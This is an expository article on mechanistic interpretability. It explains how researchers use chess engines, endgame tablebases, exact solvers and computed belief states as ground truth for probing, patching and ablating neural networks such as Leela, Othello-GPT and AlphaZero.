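# Using a stronger reference system as ground truth when interpreting another model's reasoning

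## What a reference system is and what it can certify

Training can produce a neural network that plays chess or proves theorems, but it does not show how the network does so. To find out, researchers often compare the network with a system whose answers they trust more, such as a chess engine, a program that solves the task exactly, or a proof assistant, which checks mathematical proofs step by step. The trusted system is called the *reference system*, and researchers use its answers as ground truth, the standard for examining the network. This practice belongs mostly to interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. Much of the evidence comes from chess because its rules are exact, its best programs are far stronger than any human, and anyone can download a strong chess network and examine its internals.

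*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a chess program built around a neural network. It examines only Leela's policy network, which turns a position into a probability for each legal move in one pass, without trying out continuations. In one example puzzle from the paper, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. This sequence is the puzzle's *principal variation*, the line of best play for both sides, and no other first move wins. A *move* here means one turn by one player, so the rook's checkmate is the third move, although most chess players would call it White's second.

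Suppose a language model plays the knight to g6 and explains that the pawn must take, and then the rook mates on h4. We can ask whether the move is right, whether the explanation is true, and whether the model used this line to choose the move. It might instead have relied on a learned pattern, for example that knight sacrifices close to the enemy king tend to work, and generated the explanation separately.

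Reasoning is *correct* when its claims are true of the task, and *faithful* when it reflects what produced the answer. If a chess model picks a knight move by pattern matching and then writes out the line that leads to checkmate, its reasoning is correct but unfaithful. Reasoning can also be faithful but incorrect, as when a model miscalculates, chooses the right move because of the miscalculation, and writes the miscalculation down.

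Comparing the move with the reference's move settles whether it is right. Checking the explanation takes more work because somebody has to split it into claims, and even in this small puzzle the claims need different references. Anyone can confirm from the rules alone, by listing legal moves, that the pawn capture is Black's only reply and that the rook then gives mate. Confirming that no other first move wins requires considering every alternative and everything that could follow, and for most positions an engine's judgement is the best evidence available.

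Neither check shows what the network did. A stronger engine would give the same line with more authority, but the line would still be a fact about chess. The reference does help researchers decide where to look inside the network. Jenner and colleagues reasoned that if Leela was looking ahead, information stored at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, and they measured inside the network whether it did. The reference stops helping when the model follows a different line, because researchers then have no known line to search for. Jenner and colleagues therefore discarded the puzzles that Leela got wrong.

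### Kinds of reference

Reference systems differ in why their answers can be trusted. Some are *exact*, meaning that they are correct by construction, so only a bug could make them wrong. The rules of a game are the simplest example. They can certify that a move is legal or that a position is checkmate, but not whether a legal move is good. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) used the rules to check the legality of moves that language models proposed in 1,500 positions, and the engine Stockfish 17.1 to judge their quality. They regard the rise in illegal moves on unfamiliar positions as their most robust evidence that the models generalise badly, because the rules are the same in every position.

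An endgame tablebase extends this exactness from single moves to the outcome of the game. Its makers start from every checkmate with a given set of pieces and work backwards. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. Positions this procedure never reaches are draws. Captures lead into tables with fewer pieces, so the smaller tables must be built first. According to *Op1*, an announcement from the free chess site Lichess, the tables are complete up to seven pieces, including kings, which is about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions. With eight pieces there are about 3.8 × 10^16, and the new partial table covers 1.3% of them, though these include about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in real games. A game starts with 32 pieces, and even full eight-piece tables are not expected soon.

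The endgame tables leave out castling, and the new eight-piece tables measure distance to the next capture, promotion or mate while ignoring the fifty-move rule. Under that rule, a long stretch with no capture or pawn move ends in a draw, so some of the wins in these tables would be draws in an actual game. Within those limits, the tables are as good a standard as chess offers. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) used the tables of up to seven pieces as ground truth to test how often Leela finds exact solutions.

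For some games the calculation reaches the starting position. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) distinguishes three kinds of solution. An ultra-weak solution proves the result of perfect play, possibly without giving a way to achieve it. A weak solution adds a strategy from the starting position, and a strong solution gives one from every position that can arise. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved by computation that perfect play in Othello is a draw, and the accompanying software never does worse than a draw against a player who departs from optimal play. That fits the definition of a weak solution. It leaves many of Othello's roughly 10^28 positions unsolved, so a researcher who tests a network on arbitrary positions still has to solve each one. Nobody has solved chess even in the ultra-weak sense, but a tablebase is in effect a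 strong solution for a small subset of chess positions.

Exact answers can also be too coarse. The work on Nine Men's Morris notes that many theoretical draws are difficult in practice for one player, who will lose after a single mistake. A table marks all of these positions as draws. If a network ranks one drawn position above another, the table can neither confirm nor refute the ranking, which may well reflect a difference that matters against fallible opponents.

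Outside board games, exact solvers do the same job for tasks small enough to compute, such as finding the shortest path through a maze. In mathematics, people or programs can write statements and proofs in the formal language of a proof assistant, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every inference. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. However, the kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the meaning of the original English sentence, and the translation can be wrong.

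Engines and stronger learned models offer no such guarantee. We trust them because of their track record, such as an engine's wins or a model's scores on problems with known answers. That record may be excellent evidence of accuracy on average, but the reference can still be wrong about the position under study. Two such references are also not always independent. Stockfish 19, the 2026 release of the leading open-source engine, contains a small neural network whose hundreds of billions of training positions were all "consistently rescored using a strong Leela net". Some of Stockfish's agreement with Leela may therefore come from this training.

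### How an engine produces an evaluation

The basic method is minimax search. The program tries each of its own moves, each reply, and so on to some depth. It scores every final position, then works backward from these scores, assuming that White picks the highest and Black the lowest. In the running puzzle, three moves are enough to count the knight move as a win, because the knight goes to g6, the pawn capture is the only reply, and the rook mates. The principal variation is the sequence in which both sides choose their best-scoring move at every step. When several moves score about the same, the engine could have printed a different line, so studies that use the printed line as a standard look for positions with a single best line.

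A chess engine can search every move only to a shallow depth, where depth counts turns by either player. The Stockfish documentation estimates that an engine examining millions of positions per second would reach depth 8, perhaps 10, if it looked at everything. Engines reach depth 30 or 50 by searching selectively. They *prune* moves that look unpromising, search others to *reduced* depth, and *extend* the search of important ones such as checks. At depth 50, Stockfish 15.1 considers about 1.5 moves per turn on average, which gives 1.5^50, or about 640 million positions. A full tree with thirty moves per turn would have around 7 × 10^73. A depth-50 search therefore does not rule out surprises within fifty turns, and Stockfish can miss short checkmates that a plain minimax search would have found at lower depth.

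Engines traditionally state the result in pawns or in *centipawns*, hundredths of a pawn. The unit has drifted away from its name. In current versions of Stockfish, +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning and 0.00 means an almost certain draw, in games of the engine against itself at a fixed time limit. Against other opponents the chances differ. The conversion is also a matter of convention. A forum question, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, quotes the site's own formula:

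Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

At +1.00 this comes to 59%. Stockfish's curve gives a 50% chance of a win and a nearly 50% chance of a draw, for an expected score of about 75%. The Stockfish developers also refit their curve from time to time. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records a refit in September 2026 that changed the displayed numbers but not the engine's play.

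Studies of other models mostly use differences between evaluations. Pleiss and colleagues score a move by its *centipawn loss*, min(max(0, before − after), 1000), where "before" and "after" are the evaluations of the position from the mover's side. A loss under 10 means the move is about as good as the engine's own choice, and a loss well over 100 means it is a blunder. They call the measure heuristic, and one reason it is heuristic is that it can hide the engine's errors. If the engine underrated the model's move and the evaluation rises after the move is played, the formula sets the loss to zero.

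Plaskett's puzzle, an endgame study composed in 1970 in which White wins by giving up material, shows how much search depth can matter. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, ran Stockfish 14 on it. After 77 seconds, at depth 30, the engine put White 2.84 pawns behind and left the winning move out of its top five. After 18 minutes, at depth 39, it ranked that move first, at +3.99. The three researchers attribute the delay to the engine's search shortcuts, since a sacrifice probably lands near the end of the move list, where it gets a shallower search. In a corrected version of the puzzle, the forced mate is 30 turns deep, and Stockfish found it only at a nominal depth of 37.

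The reference system's version also matters. Stockfish 19 is up to 44 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 18, which gives it an expected score of about 56% in a match between the two. Stockfish 18 was up to 46 points stronger than Stockfish 17. Each release is a better reference than the last and therefore reverses some earlier evaluations. An evaluation quoted without its version and search depth is hard to interpret and even harder to reproduce.

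### Tools for looking inside the network

An *activation* is a number that a network computes at an internal layer for a given input. Leela's policy network has 15 layers and keeps 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, so every layer yields about 49,000 for one position. These contain everything that one layer passes to the next, but they are unreadable in raw form. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons tend to respond to several kinds of feature at once, so reading one number at a time reveals little. The tools below can be used to answer narrower questions about the activations.

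A *probe* is a simple predictor trained to read a property out of activations. The reference often supplies the labels, such as which side an engine says stands better. If the probe predicts well on new positions, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract, but the network may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and would use them only to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. Because the board determines the best line, a powerful enough probe could also work out that line itself from the raw position, even if the network had not. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and run them on untrained networks as a control. Jenner and colleagues' probe for the third move reached 92% accuracy on Leela and 15% on a copy with random weights.

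The *logit lens*, introduced in a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, feeds the activations after an intermediate layer straight into the network's output stage, which converts them into probabilities. These show roughly what the network would answer if it had to stop at that layer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used the lens to track, layer by layer, the probability that a language model would produce a word it had been told not to produce, and found that failures and successes diverged in the late layers. Because this finding was only observational, the same work used an intervention to test whether those layers caused the failures. When the lens does not show the answer at an early layer, the evidence is weaker still, because the layer may hold the answer in a format that the output stage cannot read.

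*Activation patching* intervenes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Run the model on a sentence about the Louvre and save its activations. Then run it on the Colosseum sentence, overwrite one chosen component with the saved values, and see how far the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. In chess the pair would be a puzzle and the same board with one small alteration. Copying activations from the altered ("corrupted") run into the original ("clean") run tests whether the component is *necessary* for the behaviour. Copying from clean to corrupted tests whether it is *sufficient* to restore it, and a common score for this is

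(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the model's output measure in that run, so that 1 means full recovery. These tests can disagree. If either of two components can do a job alone, corrupting one of them changes nothing; if the job needs both, restoring one of them changes nothing.

Patching shows that a component carries something that matters to the output, for the difference between those particular inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the result does not establish anything about other inputs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that varying the type of corruption and the output measure can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Grant, Han and colleagues showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that patching often puts the network into a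 state that no real input would produce. In light of their work, the statement in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that patching allows "definitive causal claims" looks too strong. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Later layers sometimes ignore the discrepancy, but it can also activate a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive, and the output then confirms the hypothesis for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about how common a related failure is in practice.

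*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs, and measures the effect on performance. If performance collapses, either the network relied on the component or the replacement value itself did the damage, since zero is not a neutral value for a network. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that the result depends on the replacement value, the output measure and the comparison inputs, and that papers often leave these choices implicit. A component may still matter if performance holds up without it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when the usual one fails, making up for about 70% of the loss in one case. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that patching any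 one of several components can be enough to flip a decision even when removing any one of them never is.

Because a single intervention can mislead, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for a pattern of them: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples held back from the analysis. For the puzzle, part of that pattern would be that disturbing the activations at h4 or cutting the route from h4 to g6 makes the knight move less likely, and that both effects recur on the corresponding squares of puzzles not used to form the hypothesis.

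## Comparing internal states with exactly computed ones

For most tasks, nobody knows what a network's middle layers should represent. But some tasks are simple enough that a short program can compute the correct intermediate state after every step. Researchers can then compare that state with the network's activations at the same step. Because the reference is exact, the only remaining questions are whether the network represents that state and whether it uses it.

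### Boards reconstructed from lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) established this approach using Othello, a game in which each move flips the opposing discs caught in a line between two of the mover's own. The paper describes Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the names of squares, such as "E3", and had to predict a legal next one without being given the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. The rate was still only 0.02% when the training games excluded one of the four possible opening moves, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

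A program that replays the moves gives the exact contents of every square, and Li and colleagues trained probes to recover them from the network's activations. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Slightly more powerful probes cut the error to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output was a board with one square changed, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on that board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked equally well for boards that no legal game can produce. This is strong evidence that the network uses the board information, since it could not have learned the right moves for those boards from its training games.

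The linear probes failed because of how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Linear accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. The black-and-white labels were correct for every square but did not match the way the network stored the board. With the new labels, adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was enough to flip a disc, leaving 0.10 errors per position.

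Nanda and colleagues also found a limit to the board explanation. They compared the layer at which the whole board became readable with the layer at which the logit lens gave the correct legal moves. From the middle of the game onwards, the moves sometimes came first, and more often as the board filled up. The network cannot have derived those moves from a finished board. Yet editing the board still changed the moves in late positions, with only 0.112 errors. They guess that several *circuits*, groups of components that carry out a computation together, work side by side, and that some need only part of the board.

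Both studies relied on random games, and the same techniques had worked poorly on a network trained on human Othello games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there had been too few human games, and trained networks on 16 million human chess games from Lichess. Linear probes on the larger of two networks classified 99.6% of squares correctly, against 74.7% on an untrained copy. Karvonen then picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's vector from the activations, without changing the list of moves. This edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92%. As a side effect, it made other pawns less distinct in the probe's output.

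The chess network also encoded how strong the players were, which the rules of the game don't determine. A probe could separate players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on the untrained copy. In games that started with 20 random moves, adding a "skill" vector raised the network's win rate against Stockfish's weakest level from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill labels were the players' recorded ratings, but labels for concepts such as king safety have to come from an engine.

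Later work repeated the board result and made the tests stricter. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found the board in seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and the models' board features closely resembled one another. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) tested grids of digits with Sudoku's row, column and box constraints. Overwriting the activations to encode a digit as already present in a cell's row, column and box changed the top prediction in 99% of cases. That alone is weak evidence, because simply damaging the activations could also change a prediction. But after edits at the third and fourth layers, the new prediction was a valid placement on the original grid about three times in four, which is stronger evidence because it shows that most of the stored grid had survived.

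*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports the cleanest test of whether models use the states represented in their activations. The models tracked a state through a series of explicit moves, and the experimenters wrote a false current state into the activations just before the next move. The models applied the real next move to the false state. If the task were to keep a running total, an experimenter might overwrite a 4 with a 7, and the model would then answer 9 if the next instruction was "add 2" and 10 if it was "add 3". The same edit led to different answers depending on the next move, so it had changed an input to the computation rather than merely pushing the model towards one particular answer.

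### Beliefs about a hidden process

A list of Othello moves determines the board, but in other tasks the observations leave the state uncertain, so the exact reference is a probability distribution. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) worked with *hidden Markov models*, which are sources with a few hidden states. At each step, the source emits a symbol and may then switch states. An observer who knows the source's probabilities can use Bayes' rule to compute how likely each hidden state is given the symbols so far. This distribution is called the *belief state*.

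Take a source with two hidden states, A and B. It emits "1" with probability 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B, and "0" otherwise. After each symbol it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. An observer who starts at even odds and sees a "1" computes

P(A) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.727

The source may now switch, so the probability that it is in A for the next symbol is

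0.9 × 0.727 + 0.1 × 0.273 ≈ 0.682

A second "1" would raise this figure to 0.781, and a "0" would lower it to 0.404. Shai and colleagues write both steps as one formula:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the row of current probabilities, and each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting symbol x and moving to the column's state, starting from the row's state. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the example, T⁽¹⁾ has the rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.03, 0.27). Multiplying η = (0.5, 0.5) by T⁽¹⁾ gives (0.375, 0.175), and dividing by the sum, 0.55, gives 0.682 and 0.318 again.

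The network should be compared with the 0.682, not with the source's true state. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) points out that a predictor generally cannot infer the true state from the visible symbols, so a probe trained to identify that state would often be wrong even on a perfect network.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from such sources. They computed the exact belief state for each sequence and fitted a linear map from the network's activations to that state. For one source with three hidden states, the reachable belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and the map recovered this fractal from 64 activations. The shape emerged gradually during training. It also appeared on data left out of the fit, and it collapsed when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which activations.

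A linear probe can sometimes recover the belief state from a network that stores only its prediction for the next symbol. In the two-state example, the chance that the next symbol is "1" is 0.3 + 0.5b, where b is the probability of A, so the probe could recover b from that prediction alone. The three-state source has the same weakness. The researchers therefore added a source in which different belief states can imply the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched distances between the exact belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). They matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (0.31). For this source, the belief state was readable only from all the layers together.

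Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 experiments left open whether the networks actually perform Bayesian updates. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without a linear representation of the belief states. So although training tends to produce the linear geometry, good prediction alone does not guarantee it.

A follow-up paper, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), describes how attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between positions, builds up the geometry. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) considers sources made of independent parts. A network can keep a separate belief state for each part, so three parts with three states each need 6 dimensions instead of 26. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended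 this to parts that influence each other and tested whether the network uses the separate beliefs. They replaced the belief about one of two interacting agents with one taken from another sequence. This moved the network's prediction about 98% of the way to the exact Bayesian prediction for the altered beliefs. Such edits worked poorly for some other processes.

All of these networks had learned from the artificial sources themselves. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead gave six existing language models prompts of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models. They designed three of the four families of sources for the study, so the models' training data is unlikely to have included them. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers edited the models' activations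 to represent a different belief state, the predictions shifted to match it, and edits in the last third of the layers were most effective. However, the problem from the two-state example also applies here. A belief state contains the next-symbol prediction, and the edits may have worked through that part alone. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

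The evidence is weaker for natural-looking text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary prose while pushing its activations, at each token, along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction changed according to a known rule that allowed switches only between neighbours on a ring. Because Jerpelea controlled the process, the exact belief state was still computable. A small model trained on the text encoded this belief state with an R² of 0.49, but a control model trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven at random reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score thus seems to come from recognising which direction is active, and only the remaining 0.08 can reflect knowledge of how the hidden variable moves.

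### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small warehouse, and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers looking for a plan inside a network that plays the game could use a solver's optimal solution as the reference, or the moves the network goes on to make. If the network has a poor plan, a probe for the optimal solution would miss it.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the network's own later moves. The network in question learned by trial and error and has no built-in search. For each square, the probe has to predict from which direction the player will next step onto it. The predictions tend to form connected paths, the paths develop over successive rounds of computation, and they seem to run to the end of the episode. (The work on look-ahead in Leela makes the opposite choice and takes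 the best line of play as its reference.)

A network's later moves are easy to record exactly, but they are only indirect evidence of a plan, since the plan may change along the way. The same researchers ran into this difficulty with a simplified Pac-Man. Probes trained on the label that had worked in Sokoban found little, and the researchers had to try other labels before finding one that a probe could predict. Even then the scores were fairly low, perhaps because, as they suggest, the new label was only correlated with what the network was planning.

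### Networks with a built-in algorithm

An exact board or belief state specifies what a network should compute at some point, but not the steps it takes to get there. One way to know the steps is to build them in with Tracr, a tool that translates short programs directly into the weights of a transformer. The resulting network runs a known algorithm, but it is very unlike a trained network because most of its weights and activations are zero. A method for finding circuits might therefore do well on it and fail on more realistic networks.

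For *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more natural networks to follow known algorithms. Their collection has 86 small transformers, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. The training uses *interchange interventions*, in which the researchers replace a component's activation with its value from another input, make the corresponding swap in the program, and penalise the network if the outputs differ. An earlier version of this training allowed components with no counterpart in the program to influence the output. Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty, which applies whenever overwriting such a component changes the output. They trained until the networks met both conditions on every validation case.

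When the true circuit is known, researchers can grade methods that search for circuits. Each method ranks the connections in the network by how likely they are to belong to the circuit. The grade is the probability that a true connection ranks above a false one, so guessing earns 0.5. On 16 of the networks, a method called ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can mask out. A randomly chosen grade for ACDC was higher than one for subnetwork probing about 74% of the time (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, on circuits that mostly came from manual analysis, had not found a clear difference between the two methods. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, did poorly, but a refined version did about as well as ACDC.

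These rankings may not hold for other networks. Gradients in the benchmark networks are unusually small, possibly because of the training procedure, and this could put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. When the researchers replaced activations with zeros instead of values from other inputs, components outside the built-in circuit also affected the output. This may only confirm that zero is a bad replacement value, or it may mean that the built-in circuit is incomplete. The networks are also tiny and perform one task each. Gupta and colleagues treat the benchmark as a minimum requirement, because a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a large language model.

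### When several explanations fit equally well

All this work assumes that there is one correct account of a network's algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". These two always give the same answer, but their intermediate results can differ. When both inputs are true, the first method's intermediate results ("a or b" and "a and b") are both true, while the second's are both false. They are therefore different algorithms, and one would expect inspecting the network to show which one it uses.

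Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons in each subnetwork could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways consistent with the activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that matched them under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

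The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. The result also casts some doubt on networks with built-in algorithms, because their makers use interchange interventions to certify them. Penalising outside components narrows down where the algorithm can be, but does not exclude a second algorithm that fits the same components.

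Whether incompatible explanations of a network are a problem depends on their purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or steer a network can likewise accept incompatible explanations of it. This is harder for someone who wants to know whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, because the same statement can be faithful under one explanation and unfaithful under another.

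Another response is to test explanations more strictly. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) object that interchange interventions, as researchers usually score them, compare only outputs and never directly check intermediate steps. Their criteria require each step of the proposed algorithm to match the network's internal state, and the output to stay the same when the algorithm's step replaces the network's. Both conditions must hold for each step alone and for all the steps up to that point combined, since small errors can add up.

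Palumbo and colleagues applied these tests to a transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and five variables can be made true. A solver had supplied the correct answers for training. The analysis indicated that the network first parses the clauses and then checks the 32 possible assignments of true and false. Stricter tests like these will eliminate some wrong accounts, but they may leave more than one, because the logic-gate readings of the XOR network also had to agree with the neurons at every step, and hundreds per circuit did. Palumbo and colleagues say that their conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient.

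Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks run the same algorithm without identifying that algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing components that do not matter for the task. Two networks count as equivalent if the internal representations of one are no more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. To calibrate the score, which runs from 0 to 1, they wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks from each. The four programs that sort the list scored 0.43 on average among themselves, and 0.01 against the two that count. On a sentence-completion task, the language models GPT-2 and Pythia scored 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, in line with earlier findings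 that the families use different circuits. The method could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one. But if several incompatible explanations fit the small model, showing that the large one is equivalent does not help researchers choose between them.

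## Testing a network for concepts that an engine computes

Researchers who want to probe a network for king safety need a definition of it, because the rules of chess do not provide one. Chess programmers have written many. Before engines used neural networks, they evaluated a position by adding up handwritten terms for material, mobility, king safety and so on. Each term is a small program that turns a position into a number, so it can label as many positions as a probe needs. The program computes its formula correctly every time, but the formula is only a programmer's estimate of what matters in chess, and a network that plays better than the engine may have found a better one.

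*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used such terms to examine AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a *value*, the expected result of the game. A tree search uses both outputs, but the paper studied only the network.

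### Labels from Stockfish 8

McGrath and colleagues took many of their labels from Stockfish 8, released in 2016. Its *material* term gives each piece a value that depends on the phase of the game. *Imbalance* rewards certain combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops. *Threats* covers dangers such as undefended pieces and pawn advances that would attack a more valuable piece. Stockfish computes most terms for both sides, takes the difference, and blends a middlegame value with an endgame value. The researchers added 116 concepts of their own, most of them narrower, such as whether a player can capture the opposing queen.

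They deliberately chose an old version, Stockfish 8. It was AlphaZero's opponent in its published matches, and a 2019 book by Sadler and Regan had already compared how the two play. From version 12, in 2020, Stockfish used a neural network as its main evaluation, but later work has kept using the old evaluation terms. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) describes a system that used Stockfish 8's scores for 200,000 positions to find concepts in a Leela network, then gave those concepts to a language model that writes chess commentary. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) defends the choice, arguing that the engine's strength does not matter because the terms serve as interpretable functions of the position.

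That defence holds if the question is whether the activations contain the quantity Stockfish 8 computes. But it doesn't justify concluding that the network lacks the concept when the match is poor.

### Fitting and reading the probes

McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games from the ChessBase archive, removed duplicate positions, and sampled 100,000 positions for training, with 30,000 each for validation and testing. For yes-or-no concepts they balanced the two answers, which left as few as 50,363 training positions for the rarest. A longer preprint of the paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), states the loss for a numerical concept, which is equivalent to

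(1/N) Σₙ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

Here zₙ is the list of activations at one layer for position n, cₙ is the label, and w and b are the weights and constant that the probe learns. The first term is the average squared error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A weight stays nonzero only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. AlphaZero has 16,384 activations per layer, so without a penalty the probe could easily fit chance patterns in the training positions. The researchers chose λ from 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 using the validation positions. For yes-or-no concepts, a logistic function turns the weighted sum into a probability.

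They scored numerical concepts by

R² = 1 − Σ(c − prediction)² / Σ(c − average)²

so a probe that always guesses the average gets 0. For yes-or-no concepts the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, which makes 75% correct a score of 0.5.

Repeating this for all 20 layers and many stages of training gives a grid of scores for each concept, which McGrath and colleagues call a what–when–where plot. One edge of the grid, layer 0, is the raw input, so the probe can read a concept that scores well there directly from the board. Another edge, training step 0, is a network with random weights. A concept that AlphaZero has learned to compute scores low along both edges and higher inside. The network cannot add information about a position beyond what the board contains, so a higher score means it has put that information into a form a weighted sum can extract. As a further control, probes for random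 labels scored zero everywhere.

| Concept | Result in AlphaZero's network |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | R² above 0.75 after layer 10, from 64,000 training steps |
| Whether a queen can be captured | High, after a rise over the first layers |
| Whether the opponent threatens mate in one | Rises through the whole network |
| Threats | Fairly low; peaks at an early layer, then falls |
| Material | Falls in the later layers after 100,000 steps |
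| Imbalance | Readable from early layers, not from the last |
| Pawns on the same colour as one's own bishop | Low even at its best |

Many concepts became readable around step 32,000 of the million training steps, when AlphaZero's choice of openings was also changing fast. In the trained network, most scores stopped improving by about layer 10. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later layers either select the move or compute something not on their list of concepts.

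### A match that rises and then falls

For threats, AlphaZero's agreement with Stockfish 8 improved during training and then worsened as AlphaZero grew stronger. Agreement on material followed a similar course in the later layers. In the fully trained network, agreement on threats, material and imbalance also peaked at an early layer and then declined with depth. A decline with depth could simply mean that the network uses a quantity in an intermediate step and then discards it. A decline with training is more surprising because the network had matched Stockfish's formula more closely when it was weaker.

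One explanation is that AlphaZero learned to value material in ways the formula doesn't capture. Sadler and Regan had suggested from its games that it treats material differently from Stockfish 8. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, compared games between versions from different stages of training before seeing the probe results. He thought the version at 32,000 steps underestimated the long-term sacrifices of the version at 64,000 steps. If AlphaZero learned when to give up material, its evaluations should differ more from a term that mostly counts material.

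Low scores could also come from the probe itself. The plain difference in piece values is exactly a weighted sum of the raw input, so a linear probe should be able to compute it perfectly at layer 0. In the preprint it could not, and the difference became predictable only after training. The sparsity penalty had kept the probe from putting a weight on every square where a piece might stand. Low scores for threats may partly have the same cause, because a capture can happen anywhere on the board and a sparse probe will tend to cover only the most likely squares.

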